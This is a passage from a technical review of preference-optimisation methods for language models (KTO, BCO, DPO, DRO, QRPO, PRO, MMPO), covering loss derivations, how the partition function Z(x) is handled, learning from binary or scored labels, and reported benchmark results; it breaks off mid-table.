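For example, with a = −2 and b = −3, DPO's loss is 0.31. BCO's loss is 2.18 with no shift and 0.95 with the best shift, δ = −2.5, which is still three times DPO's. Jung and colleagues point out that minimising an upper bound doesn't always minimise the quantity it bounds.

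The argument is weaker for real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The algebra works for any two numbers, but if each prompt has only one response, the good and bad responses answer different prompts. The difference between their implicit rewards then includes two different values of Z(x), which don't cancel, so BCO's loss is no longer an upper bound on the loss for any real comparison. Jung and colleagues didn't test this case, because every prompt in their experiments had two labelled responses.

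### What a shared threshold gets wrong

Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have three possible answers, with the same reference probabilities as in the rice example and β = 1. The rewards are 4, 3 and 0 on the easy prompt and 1, 0 and −3 on the hard one. The gaps between rewards are the same on both prompts, so the ideal policy is the same too, but the correct threshold is −3.06 on the easy prompt and −0.06 on the hard one.

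If the policy is ideal and every answer has the same number of labels, BCO's formula gives δ = −0.94 for both prompts. The table compares the actual share of thumbs-up with the share BCO predicts.

| Answer | Actual share, easy prompt | Actual share, hard prompt | BCO's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 73% | 87% |
| B | 95% | 50% | 71% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 11% |

Training should leave this policy unchanged, but BCO pushes up every answer to the easy prompt. It pushes hardest on C, the worst answer, because its prediction for C is the least accurate. On the hard prompt, it pushes down every answer, including the best. More labels wouldn't help, because no single threshold fits both prompts.

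KTO's reference point has the same problem, since the policy moves further from the reference model on some prompts than on others. Estimating the reference point from a batch adds a second problem. The average implicit reward of the policy's own responses can't be negative, so KTO sets negative estimates to zero. But the text in the batch comes from a dataset rather than the policy, and its average can easily be negative. For text from the reference model, the average is never positive.

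When Jung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with KTO, the estimate of $z_0$ fell to zero early and stayed there. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this when supervised fine-tuning has already used the same good responses, and say that developers can then set $z_0$ to zero to avoid computing the estimate. When $z_0$ is zero, KTO uses the same threshold as point-wise DPO with Z(x) = 1, and the two methods differ only in the shape of their loss.

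### Mislabelled and hard examples

The shape determines which examples the model learns from. Write t for the shifted reward, which is r̂ − δ in BCO and r̂ − βz₀ in KTO. Each loss moves the policy along ∇ log π(y | x), and for a good response the weights are

$$\text{log loss: } \beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(t)\big), \qquad \text{KTO: } \beta\,\lambda_D\,\sigma(t)\,\big(1 - \sigma(t)\big).$$

The next table leaves out β and sets $\lambda_D$ to 1.

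| Shifted reward of a good response | Weight in the log loss | Weight in KTO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At −4, the policy gives a response a low probability even though its label is good. The log loss's gradient is close to its maximum and about 56 times as large as KTO's. A value of −4 isn't extreme, since at β = 0.1 and with a threshold of zero, a 200-token response reaches it when its tokens have become about 18 per cent less likely on average.

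KTO is right to ignore the label if the user hit the wrong button. But it also ignores the label if the response is a correct answer of a kind that is hard for the model to learn, because its loss treats both cases the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore underfit, and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data. KTO also can't discount wrong labels at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. It can discount one only after other examples have moved the policy away from that response.

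The two losses also differ when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters like a response. The log loss stops pushing when σ(t) = p. With equal weights, KTO's average push is proportional to (2p − 1)σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is positive whenever p is above one half. KTO therefore keeps raising a response that 60 per cent of raters like, though more slowly than one that 99 per cent like.

Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage for KTO when raters disagree about two answers. They prove that DPO's best policy may still give the minority's choice more often, while KTO's update moves toward the majority's. With a 60–40 split and β = 0.1, DPO's best policy does this only if the reference model gave the minority's answer more than 58 times as often as the majority's. DPO's updates also move from the reference model toward the majority's answer. They stop sooner because the developer chose to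 keep the policy close to the reference model, so the theorem is weak evidence that KTO handles disagreement better.

### When one kind of label is rare

Good and bad labels rarely come in equal numbers, and KTO's two weights can compensate. If $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

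With ten bad examples for every good one, the weight on good examples, $\lambda_D$, should be 10 to 15 times the weight on bad ones, $\lambda_U$. The KTO paper found this range by experiment, but suggests giving bad examples more total weight when avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic language.

The weights also determine how much approval a response needs before KTO makes it more likely. KTO raises the probability of a response with approval rate $p$ when $\lambda_D\,p$ exceeds $\lambda_U(1-p)$. If a popular chatbot gets 19 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, balancing the classes means making $\lambda_U$ 19 times $\lambda_D$, so a response needs more than 95 per cent approval. That threshold is reasonable on a prompt where 95 per cent is typical, because the ideal policy depends only on how a prompt's responses compare with one another. But on a hard prompt where the best answer gets 90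 per cent, KTO would make that answer less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the opposite imbalance by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on all the bad examples and as few as 10 per cent of the good ones. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs. With no bad examples, KTO performed much like supervised fine-tuning. Its average over six benchmarks was 31.1 at β = 0.1 and 29.6 at β = 0.01, compared with 29.7 for fine-tuning.

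Imbalance can also distort BCO's shift, δ. BCO's published formula sets δ to the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of the good and bad responses. However, *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes standard BCO as estimating δ from both classes jointly in each batch, which lets it drift toward the larger class. For example, if a batch has one good response with an implicit reward of 1 and nine bad ones at −1, the midpoint between the class averages is 0, but the average of all ten is −0.8. The paper's method keeps a separate running average for each class and takes the midpoint.

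### KTO and BCO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, all of which are now old. They split each pair into one example labelled good and one labelled bad, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those in the dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, where DPO tended to produce long, rambling answers. The two methods did about equally well on Pythia.

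A later test used UltraFeedback and Zephyr, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. In the last column, KTO used only one response from each pair, which is half the data.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
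| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics and reasoning, and full KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA. The shape of the loss seems to have mattered, because replacing it with a log loss lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH.

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the one-response test with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained with DPO beat the dataset's own answers 60.0 per cent of the time. The KTO model did so 65.2 per cent of the time when trained on all the responses and 63.1 per cent when trained on one per prompt, which cut the data by 72 per cent. The 90 per cent margins of error were about 3.6 points, so KTO with one response per prompt kept up with DPO but did not clearly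 beat it. In a separate test with human judges, KTO with all the responses won 72.9 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 62.1 per cent, a significant difference.

These tests removed the second response, but the labels still came from comparisons. A good label meant that the response was preferred to another answer to the same prompt. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without that comparison, so their ratings depend on each user's own standard and on who chooses to click.

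Jung and colleagues got less favorable results for KTO. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Capybara, another set of pairs, and used GPT-4o as the judge. BCO did about as well as DPO, while KTO generally did worse. BCO without its shift also did worse than DPO, and stayed about as close to the reference model as KTO did.

The next experiment used HelpSteer2, where people had scored each response. For KTO and BCO, a helpfulness score of 4 became a thumbs-up and anything lower a thumbs-down, while DPO used pairs of responses ordered by score. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones. The table shows results for two models that had already gone through alignment. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and results on the other two benchmarks are win rates in per cent.

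| Model and method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 8.28 | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| with DPO | 8.17 | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| with KTO | 8.24 | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| with BCO | 8.32 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 8.43 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| with DPO | 8.40 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| with KTO | 8.30 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| with BCO | 8.59 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

KTO scored below DPO in five of the six comparisons, although one of those gaps was only 0.06 points. BCO led DPO on Arena-Hard by 1.9 points with Llama and 2.8 with Qwen, but each score had a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the ranges overlap.

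A misplaced weight may have put the KTO runs at a disadvantage. HelpSteer2 yielded about 1.6 thumbs-down labels for every thumbs-up, and Jung and colleagues write that they set $\lambda_U$, the weight on thumbs-down labels, to 1.58. KTO's rule puts the extra weight on the rarer label, which here is the thumbs-up. The mistake may be only in the text, but if the experiment used that weight, bad examples had about two and a half times the total weight of good ones.

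Jung and colleagues also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's. The shared rate can't fully explain why the two teams disagree, since Ethayarajh and colleagues also used DPO's usual rate in most of their comparisons. Each team found its own method ahead, so these results are a poor basis for ranking KTO, BCO and DPO. But they show that good and bad labels can give results close to DPO's, at least when the data contain two responses per prompt.

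### What a good or bad label refers to

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show the reason for the rating. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that the top comment in some sections of Reddit is the funniest, while the top answer on a mathematics forum is usually the most correct. KTO treats both kinds of approval alike. The paper's method, reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), attaches a stated criterion to each label, so an answer might get "yes" for accuracy and "no" for code readability.

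The researchers built the labels from comments that more than 7,000 annotators had written about pairs of responses. A language model extracted each criterion, decided whether the response met it and quoted the supporting words from the comment. The researchers dropped the 13.8 per cent of cases where a response only partly met the criterion. They kept a criterion only if all the other annotators of that response had mentioned something similar, which cut 1.2 million labels to about 100,000. In a check of 126 labels, the majority of three volunteers agreed with 88.9 per cent of them.

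Wang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model to answer yes or no to whether a response to a prompt meets a given criterion. Its reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), the log-odds of a good label, as in point-wise DPO's first step. The policy learns from this reward by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require computing Z(x). The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reward model picked the better response on two benchmarks.

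| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on pairs | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes/no labels for helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes/no labels for many criteria, tested on accuracy only | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes/no labels for many criteria, tested on a suitable one | 83.6 | 76.3 |

Yes/no labels for helpfulness alone did slightly better than comparisons of the same responses. On JudgeBench, most of the remaining gain came from giving the model a suitable criterion for each part of the test, which the Bradley-Terry model didn't have. A developer who knows what matters for a prompt can use that advantage, but the gain doesn't show that yes/no labels are more informative than comparisons.

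Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B with each kind of reward. Its score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with RLBFF and to 47.5 with the Bradley-Terry model. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the RLBFF reward model in this test generated step-by-step reasoning before answering, so the label format may explain only part of the difference.

A single label for a whole response can also penalise its good parts. If one function in a program is faulty, the program fails its tests, and KTO then makes the whole program less likely, including the functions that work. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs automatic tests on each function and adds a KTO loss for each one. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this improved on plain KTO by 11.5 per cent on BigCodeBench Hard and 7.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench. These gains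 are relative, and the original model solved only about 5 per cent of the problems on each benchmark. The labels also had to be accurate. When a language model replaced the tests as the judge of each function, it reported too many failures and the trained model got worse.

Ma and colleagues personalise a model using each user's past writing, which contains no ratings. They label that user's texts good and other people's texts bad, then train a small add-on to the model for each user. Because other people's texts are mostly competent, plain BCO would also teach the model to avoid ordinary good writing.

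Their correction treats the other people's texts as a mixture, in which a share α resembles what the target user would like. If $L^-$ is the average loss from labelling texts bad, they estimate the loss on the truly unsuitable texts as

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\Big\{0,\; L^-_{\text{others}} - \alpha\, L^-_{\text{user}}\Big\}.$$

The subtraction removes the part of the loss that comes from qualities the user shares with everyone else. Ma and colleagues report better results on five writing tasks, such as headlines and reviews, than with KTO, BCO or fine-tuning on the user's texts alone. They measured word overlap between the output and the user's actual text, so the results show closer imitation of the user's writing, but not whether the user would prefer the output.

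## Learning from numerical scores by regression

KTO and BCO apply one threshold to every prompt in a batch. A numerical score allows a separate target for each response. For a response with score r, the target for its implicit reward is r − β log Z(x), its value under the ideal policy. Point-wise DPO's squared error for continuous labels trains toward this target, so every response has a definite end point, which DPO's loss doesn't provide. Because each response has its own target, the responses can come from any source. The difficulty is that the target contains Z(x), which Cai and colleagues simply set to 1.

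### Why sampling rarely gives Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* points out that it therefore depends only on how those responses' scores are distributed, not on their text. A developer could estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$.

The exponential makes this average very unreliable. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.1. The exact value of β log Z(x) is then 5, but the responses that contribute most to it score about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and no realistic sample contains one. Ten sampled responses would typically give an estimate of about 1.3, and a million would give about 3.5.

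For n samples and scores with standard deviation σ, the QRPO paper derives the error of the estimate when n is very large:

$$\mathrm{std}\big(\beta \log \hat Z(x)\big) \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2} - 1}.$$

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about $e^{100}$ samples for each prompt. The paper rounds this to 10⁴⁰, although $e^{100}$ is closer to 10⁴³.

The figure depends heavily on the ratio of σ to β. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, a modest number of samples would be enough for the same β. A scale with a fixed maximum also makes estimation easier, because no response can score 10 standard deviations above the rest. On a scale from 0 to 4 with a small β, β log Z(x) is close to 4 + β log p, where p is the share of the reference model's responses that score 4. The developer then needs only a rough estimate of p, although that still takes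 many samples if scores of 4 are rare.

### DRO learns the missing term

Direct reward optimisation (DRO), the method in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, trains a second network, V(x), to predict β log Z(x) from the prompt. The policy and V minimise the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, V) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

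Only one value of V(x) can bring this loss to zero, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. In the rice example with β = 1, zero loss would require probabilities that add up to 21.3 if V were 0, or 0.14 if V were 5. The total is 1 only at V = 3.06, which is log Z(x). The paper proves that the ideal policy and β log Z(x) are the only solution if the dataset's responses cover everything the reference model could write and nothing else.

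Real datasets are far from meeting that condition. If each prompt has one scored response, as in a chatbot's logs, the loss is already zero when V(x) equals that response's score and the policy hasn't changed. The policy would therefore learn nothing if the value network memorised the scores. DRO relies on V to generalise, so that it predicts the usual score for each kind of prompt and the policy learns from the difference between the actual score and that prediction.

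For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the score minus the implicit reward, averaged over the dataset's responses to x. Implicit rewards start at zero, so the best V(x) is initially the average score. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above their prompt's average and lowers the probability of the others. As the policy changes, V(x) moves toward β log Z(x).

Errors in V can distort the policy considerably when β is small. If V(x) differs from its best value for the trained policy by an amount e, the paper proves that

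$$\left|\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \le \frac{2e}{\beta}\, \max_y \left|1 - \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right|,$$

where μ(y | x) is the probability of the response in the dataset. Suppose β = 0.1, e = 0.1 and the policy never gives a response more than twice its dataset probability. The bound then allows the policy's probabilities to be wrong by a factor of about 7. The bound is zero when the policy and the dataset produce the same responses equally often, which fits *DISA*'s finding that the errors cancel when the current policy generates the data.

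DRO significantly outperformed KTO in the paper's tests on UltraFeedback. The tests used T5, an older kind of language model with separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, at sizes up to 3 billion parameters. UltraFeedback also has four scored answers to each prompt, so the result may not carry over to logs with only one answer per prompt.

Later papers have criticised DRO on two grounds. The QRPO paper objects that training two networks together gives up the simplicity and stability of DPO. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that DRO treats a whole response as one action. Even if a developer scores each step of a solution, DRO can use only the total, so the policy doesn't learn which step was wrong.

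In *Reward Alignment Optimization*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2026) show that prompts with the same beginning have linked partition functions Z(x). They use this link to separate differences in reward from the unknown level. Using scores from a reward model, they report better results than existing direct methods on several models.

### QRPO replaces scores with ranks

Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) changes the reward so that its distribution, and therefore Z(x), is the same for every prompt. The new reward is the response's rank among the reference model's own responses:

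$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big\{r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big\}.$$

A response with q = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 per cent of what the reference model would write. If ties are rare, a tenth of the reference model's responses rank between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The ranks are uniform whatever the original scores looked like, so

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

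Training then takes three steps.

1. For each prompt, generate n responses with the reference model and score them.
2. For each training response, estimate q as the share of those n responses that score no higher.
3. Train the policy to minimise the squared difference between its implicit reward and q − β log Z.

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,202 and β log Z is 0.77. The table shows what training aims for at different ranks.

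| Rank q | Target implicit reward | Target probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.23 | 10 times |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | 0 | unchanged |
| 0.50 | −0.27 | 6.7% |
| 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.55% |
| 0.00 | −0.77 | 0.045% |

The ideal policy would make the reference model's responses less likely, except those above the 77th percentile, which should become more likely. It would draw 63 per cent of its responses from the top tenth and 90 per cent from the top 23 per cent. A developer would get roughly the same result by sampling 11 responses every time and keeping the best.

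A smaller β makes the targets more extreme. At β = 0.01, a top-ranked response should become about 100 times as likely, and only the top 5 per cent of responses should become more likely. This effect appeared in QRPO training on a set of preference pairs, where preferred responses had an average rank of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely.

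QRPO still worked with very small values of β, and its best chat results came at β = 0.0003. The team's explanation is that training lowers the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones, and the model generalises from this toward even better responses that aren't in the data. However, the loss does not control where the lost probability goes. With small β, the models often improved quickly and then got sharply worse.

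The QRPO team recommends a larger β and several rounds of training for models that must do many tasks, with the latest policy as the reference model in each round. If the reward stays the same, N rounds at β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N. This equivalence doesn't hold exactly for QRPO, because the ranks change with the reference model. Updating the reference model also helps the ranks distinguish good responses from excellent ones, because nearly all responses rank close to 1 once the policy is much better than its reference model.

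### How many reference responses QRPO needs

The estimated rank has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

The error for a median response is 0.50 with one reference response, 0.29 with three and 0.11 with twenty. At β = 0.1, even an error of 0.11 changes the target probability by a factor of three. For a response at the 99th percentile, the corresponding errors are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02. Squared-error training can average out some of this noise because the training data contain many similar prompts.

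The QRPO paper tested the effect of n by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from Magpie-Air, a set of synthetic instructions. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses and also judged the trained models.

| Source of the training responses | Effect of more reference responses |
|---|---|
| The reference model itself | Results kept improving |
| A stronger model | Little effect, with one or three nearly enough |

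This may be because the ranks of a stronger model's responses have smaller standard errors. Those responses usually outscore the reference model's, so their ranks are near 1. The reference model's own responses have ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, where the errors are larger.

The better source of training responses depended on β. At β = 0.1, the reference model's own responses gave better results than the stronger model's, even when ranked against relatively few reference responses. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results of all, and the reference model's own came close only when ranked against many reference responses.

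The main QRPO experiments used one reference response per prompt for Magpie-Air, three for UltraFeedback and twenty for programming problems. QRPO generally matched or beat DPO and REBEL, which trains on differences between scores.

### What the ranks cost

QRPO trains on single responses, but it also needs scores for reference responses. Scoring three reference responses for each of UltraFeedback's 61,135 training prompts adds about 183,000 scores, more than eight times the number of responses that HelpSteer2's annotators scored. In practice, a reward model does this scoring instead of people, as ArmoRM did in the chat experiments. Programming is an exception, because automatic tests can score any number of solutions. QRPO still doesn't need reinforcement learning, but a developer who has only users' ratings would first have to train a reward model on them, a step that DPO was designed to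 avoid.

Ranking also discards the spacing of the scores. Responses that score 9, 8 and 2 get the same ranks as responses that score 9, 3 and 2. A developer can apply a further function to the ranks, for example to give them a normal distribution, and still compute Z. But the function is the same for every prompt, so it can't restore the original spacing of the scores for a particular prompt. When β is small, the ideal policy is almost the same for a broad class of increasing functions.

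A rank is in effect a win rate against the reference model. With one reference response, q is the result of a single comparison, 0 or 1. Every prompt's ranks run from 0 to 1 whether the differences between its responses are serious or trivial, so QRPO has the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum identified in comparisons.

### When there are only two labels

With binary labels, ties are everywhere and the ranks are no longer uniform, so QRPO's formula for Z doesn't apply. But Z(x) has a simple form of its own. Suppose every response is either good, with reward 1, or bad, with reward 0, and a share p of the reference model's responses to the prompt are good. Then

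$$Z(x) = p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p).$$

When β is small, the second term hardly matters, and training should make each good response about 1/p times as likely. Good responses should double in probability if half the responses to a prompt are good, but gain only 11 per cent if 90 per cent are good. This adjusts the threshold to each prompt's difficulty, which KTO and BCO can't do because they share one threshold across prompts.

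The QRPO paper also derives a version for rewards with few possible values. This version estimates the share of responses with each value from samples, but still ranks the labels. A good response then has rank 1, and a bad one has rank 1 − p because it ties with all other bad ones. The next table compares the two approaches at β = 0.1. It shows each response's target probability as a multiple of its probability under the reference model.

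| Share of good responses | Good, labels 0 and 1 | Bad, labels 0 and 1 | Good, ranked labels | Bad, ranked labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.00005 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.0005 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.005 | 1.1 | 0.999 |

On hard prompts, ranking removes most of the signal. If only a fraction p = 0.01 of responses are good, a good one ranks at 1 and a bad one at 0.99, so training barely distinguishes them. Leaving the labels as 0 and 1 avoids this problem, but a sample of twenty responses will contain no good one 82 per cent of the time. The estimate of Z(x) is then 1, and a good response in the training data gets a target 22,000 times its original probability. A developer would need to set a minimum for the estimate of p. The QRPO paper leaves experiments with binary rewards to future work.

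The formula also relies on each response being always good or always bad, as when a program passes or fails its tests, but users often disagree. Suppose every response to a prompt pleases half the users. All the responses are then equally good, and the ideal policy is the reference model. At β = 0.1, the formula gives β log Z(x) = 0.93 for a 50 per cent share of thumbs-up, but the correct value is 0.5, the average reward. The average target is −0.43 for every response, so training pushes down the probability of all of them. To use thumbs from users, the developer needs to know how approval varies between responses as well as the overall share of thumbs-up.

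### PRO splits the DPO loss in two

Z(x) cancels in DPO because the loss contains only differences between implicit rewards. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, keep this property but make room for labels on single responses. Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), starts from an identity. If people prefer the first of two responses with probability p, and t is the gap between the responses' implicit rewards, DPO's average loss for the pair is

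$$-p \log \sigma(t) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-t) = -\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) t \;+\; \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-t)\right].$$

This follows from log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t. The first term on the right contains the labels and is proportional to the gap t, so it separates into one part for each response. Averaged over many pairs, it raises or lowers each response according to a signal s(y), its average win rate minus one half. The term in square brackets is a regulariser. It contains no labels and is smallest when t = 0, so it keeps the policy near the reference model.

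The first term needs only one number for each response, so that number doesn't have to come from comparisons. For thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels and for scores, Guo and colleagues use the label minus the average label. The table shows both versions for the four answers from the earlier example, with the scores divided by 10 so that the signals are similar in size.

| Answer | Score | Signal from comparisons | Signal from scores |
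|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| E | 8 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| F | 2 | −0.250 | −0.325 |
| G | 2 | −0.250 | −0.325 |

With comparisons, D's signal is three times E's, although the two answers scored almost the same. The signals from scores keep the original spacing.

If a prompt has only one labelled response, that response's label equals the prompt's average, so the signal is zero. Learning from such data requires taking the average from other prompts, which has the same weakness as a shared threshold.

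Guo and colleagues also use the split to explain why DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely. In principle, the regulariser should compare all possible responses with one another, but DPO applies it only to the two labelled ones. If both become a thousand times less likely, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The lost probability can go to responses that nobody has judged.

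Comparing all possible responses is impossible, so PRO treats the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response". The hyper response's probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no extra computation. For pairwise data and a certain setting, PRO is the same as DPO with extra comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. Because of these ties, the loss rises if both responses in a pair become less likely together.

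Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 under both the policy and the reference model. Its implicit reward is therefore close to zero, and the regulariser in effect pulls each labelled response toward its original probability. PRO doesn't estimate Z(x), and its best policy isn't exactly the ideal policy that DRO and QRPO aim for. Guo and colleagues do prove that responses with a positive signal gain probability relative to unlabelled ones, while those with a negative signal lose it. The proof requires the regulariser's coefficient, α, to be large enough. If α is too small, the loss may keep falling forever and have no best policy.

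### How PRO performed with each kind of label

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on 170,000 comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For binary training, they labelled each preferred response good and each rejected one bad. At β = 0.1, DPO's responses grew much longer during training while their quality, as rated by a language model, fell. KTO's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6. With PRO, length and quality stayed stable for both comparisons and binary labels.

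They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results over a range of β values. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) is an earlier method that learns from scores by classification and can also use pairs. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions.

| Method | Labels | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MT-Bench | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average rank on all results |
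|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | none | 8.69 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 42.23 | 6.0 |
| DPO | pairs | 18.36 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 43.45 | 3.3 |
| KTO | binary | 17.39 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 41.00 | 3.9 |
| NCA | pairs | 17.21 | 6.03 | 26.43 | 42.35 | 4.0 |
| PRO | pairs | 20.21 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 43.81 | 2.0 |
| PRO | binary | 20.46 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 42.72 | 1.7 |

PRO did about as well with binary labels as with pairs. The binary labels again came from pairs, so each prompt had one good and one bad response. The largest differences from DPO were on IFEval, where PRO led by about 10 points. On MT-Bench, PRO led NCA by only 0.03 points out of 10.

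A harder test discarded 99 per cent of the good responses from the Pythia data, leaving about 100 bad ones for every good one. With the values of β that had worked best on the full data, PRO's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses only 5.57 per cent of the time, and KTO's did so 22.56 per cent of the time. Both models produced repetitive, meaningless text, and raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. Raising α did:

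| Value of α | PRO's win rate with 1% of the good responses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35.24% |
| 17.5 | 57.21% |
| 25 | 52.02% |

The best result was higher than PRO's 53.37 per cent on the full data. Removing half of the data shouldn't normally help, so a different α might have improved the full-data result too. In this test, PRO handled extreme imbalance, but only after careful tuning. When Guo and colleagues instead discarded 99 per cent of the bad responses, PRO won 48.87 per cent of the time and KTO 48.33 per cent without such tuning, and the best α raised PRO's figure to 50.64 per cent.

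The experiments with continuous labels used UltraFeedback's scores directly and trained on either two or four responses per prompt. ARC tests school science, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Test | NCA, two responses | PRO, two responses | NCA, four responses | PRO, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 43.45 | 45.90 | 45.78 | 49.45 |
| IFEval | 27.73 | 29.31 | 28.96 | 29.43 |
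| GPQA | 31.70 | 30.80 | 32.14 | 32.81 |
| ARC | 59.39 | 59.47 | 59.61 | 59.47 |

Most of the differences between the methods are under 2 points. PRO's clearest lead was 3.67 points, on TruthfulQA with four responses. The two extra responses never scored above the best one already in the data, yet they improved PRO on three of the four tests and NCA on all four. Scores for mediocre responses therefore seem worth keeping, even when a better response to the same prompt is available.

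## Comparisons that record how much better one response is

DRO trains an extra network and QRPO scores extra responses because Z(x) doesn't cancel for a single response. In a graded comparison, such as "A is much better than C", Z(x) cancels between the two responses, as it does in DPO, and the size of the difference is still recorded. A developer who knows the reward gap therefore has a definite target for the gap in implicit rewards. The reward gap can come from a graded comparison or from subtracting one response's score from the other's. If one person judges both responses, that person's generosity or strictness cancels too, but a habit of using the ends of the scale doesn't, because it stretches every gap the person reports.

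### Soft targets

DPO treats every win as certain, so its loss keeps falling as t, the gap between the two implicit rewards, grows. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace certainty with a probability that depends on the recorded gap m. Their method, MMPO, uses

$$p = \sigma(\gamma m), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(t) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-t).$$

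The constant γ converts points on the rating scale into reward, and Kim and colleagues choose it based on accuracy on held-out pairs. The slope of the loss is σ(t) − p, which is zero when t = γm, so training stops widening the gap there. The table shows this with γ = 0.5 for answers D, E, F and G, which scored 9, 8, 2 and 2.

| Pair | Score gap | Target probability that the first wins | Gap in implicit reward at which training stops |
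|---|---|---|---|
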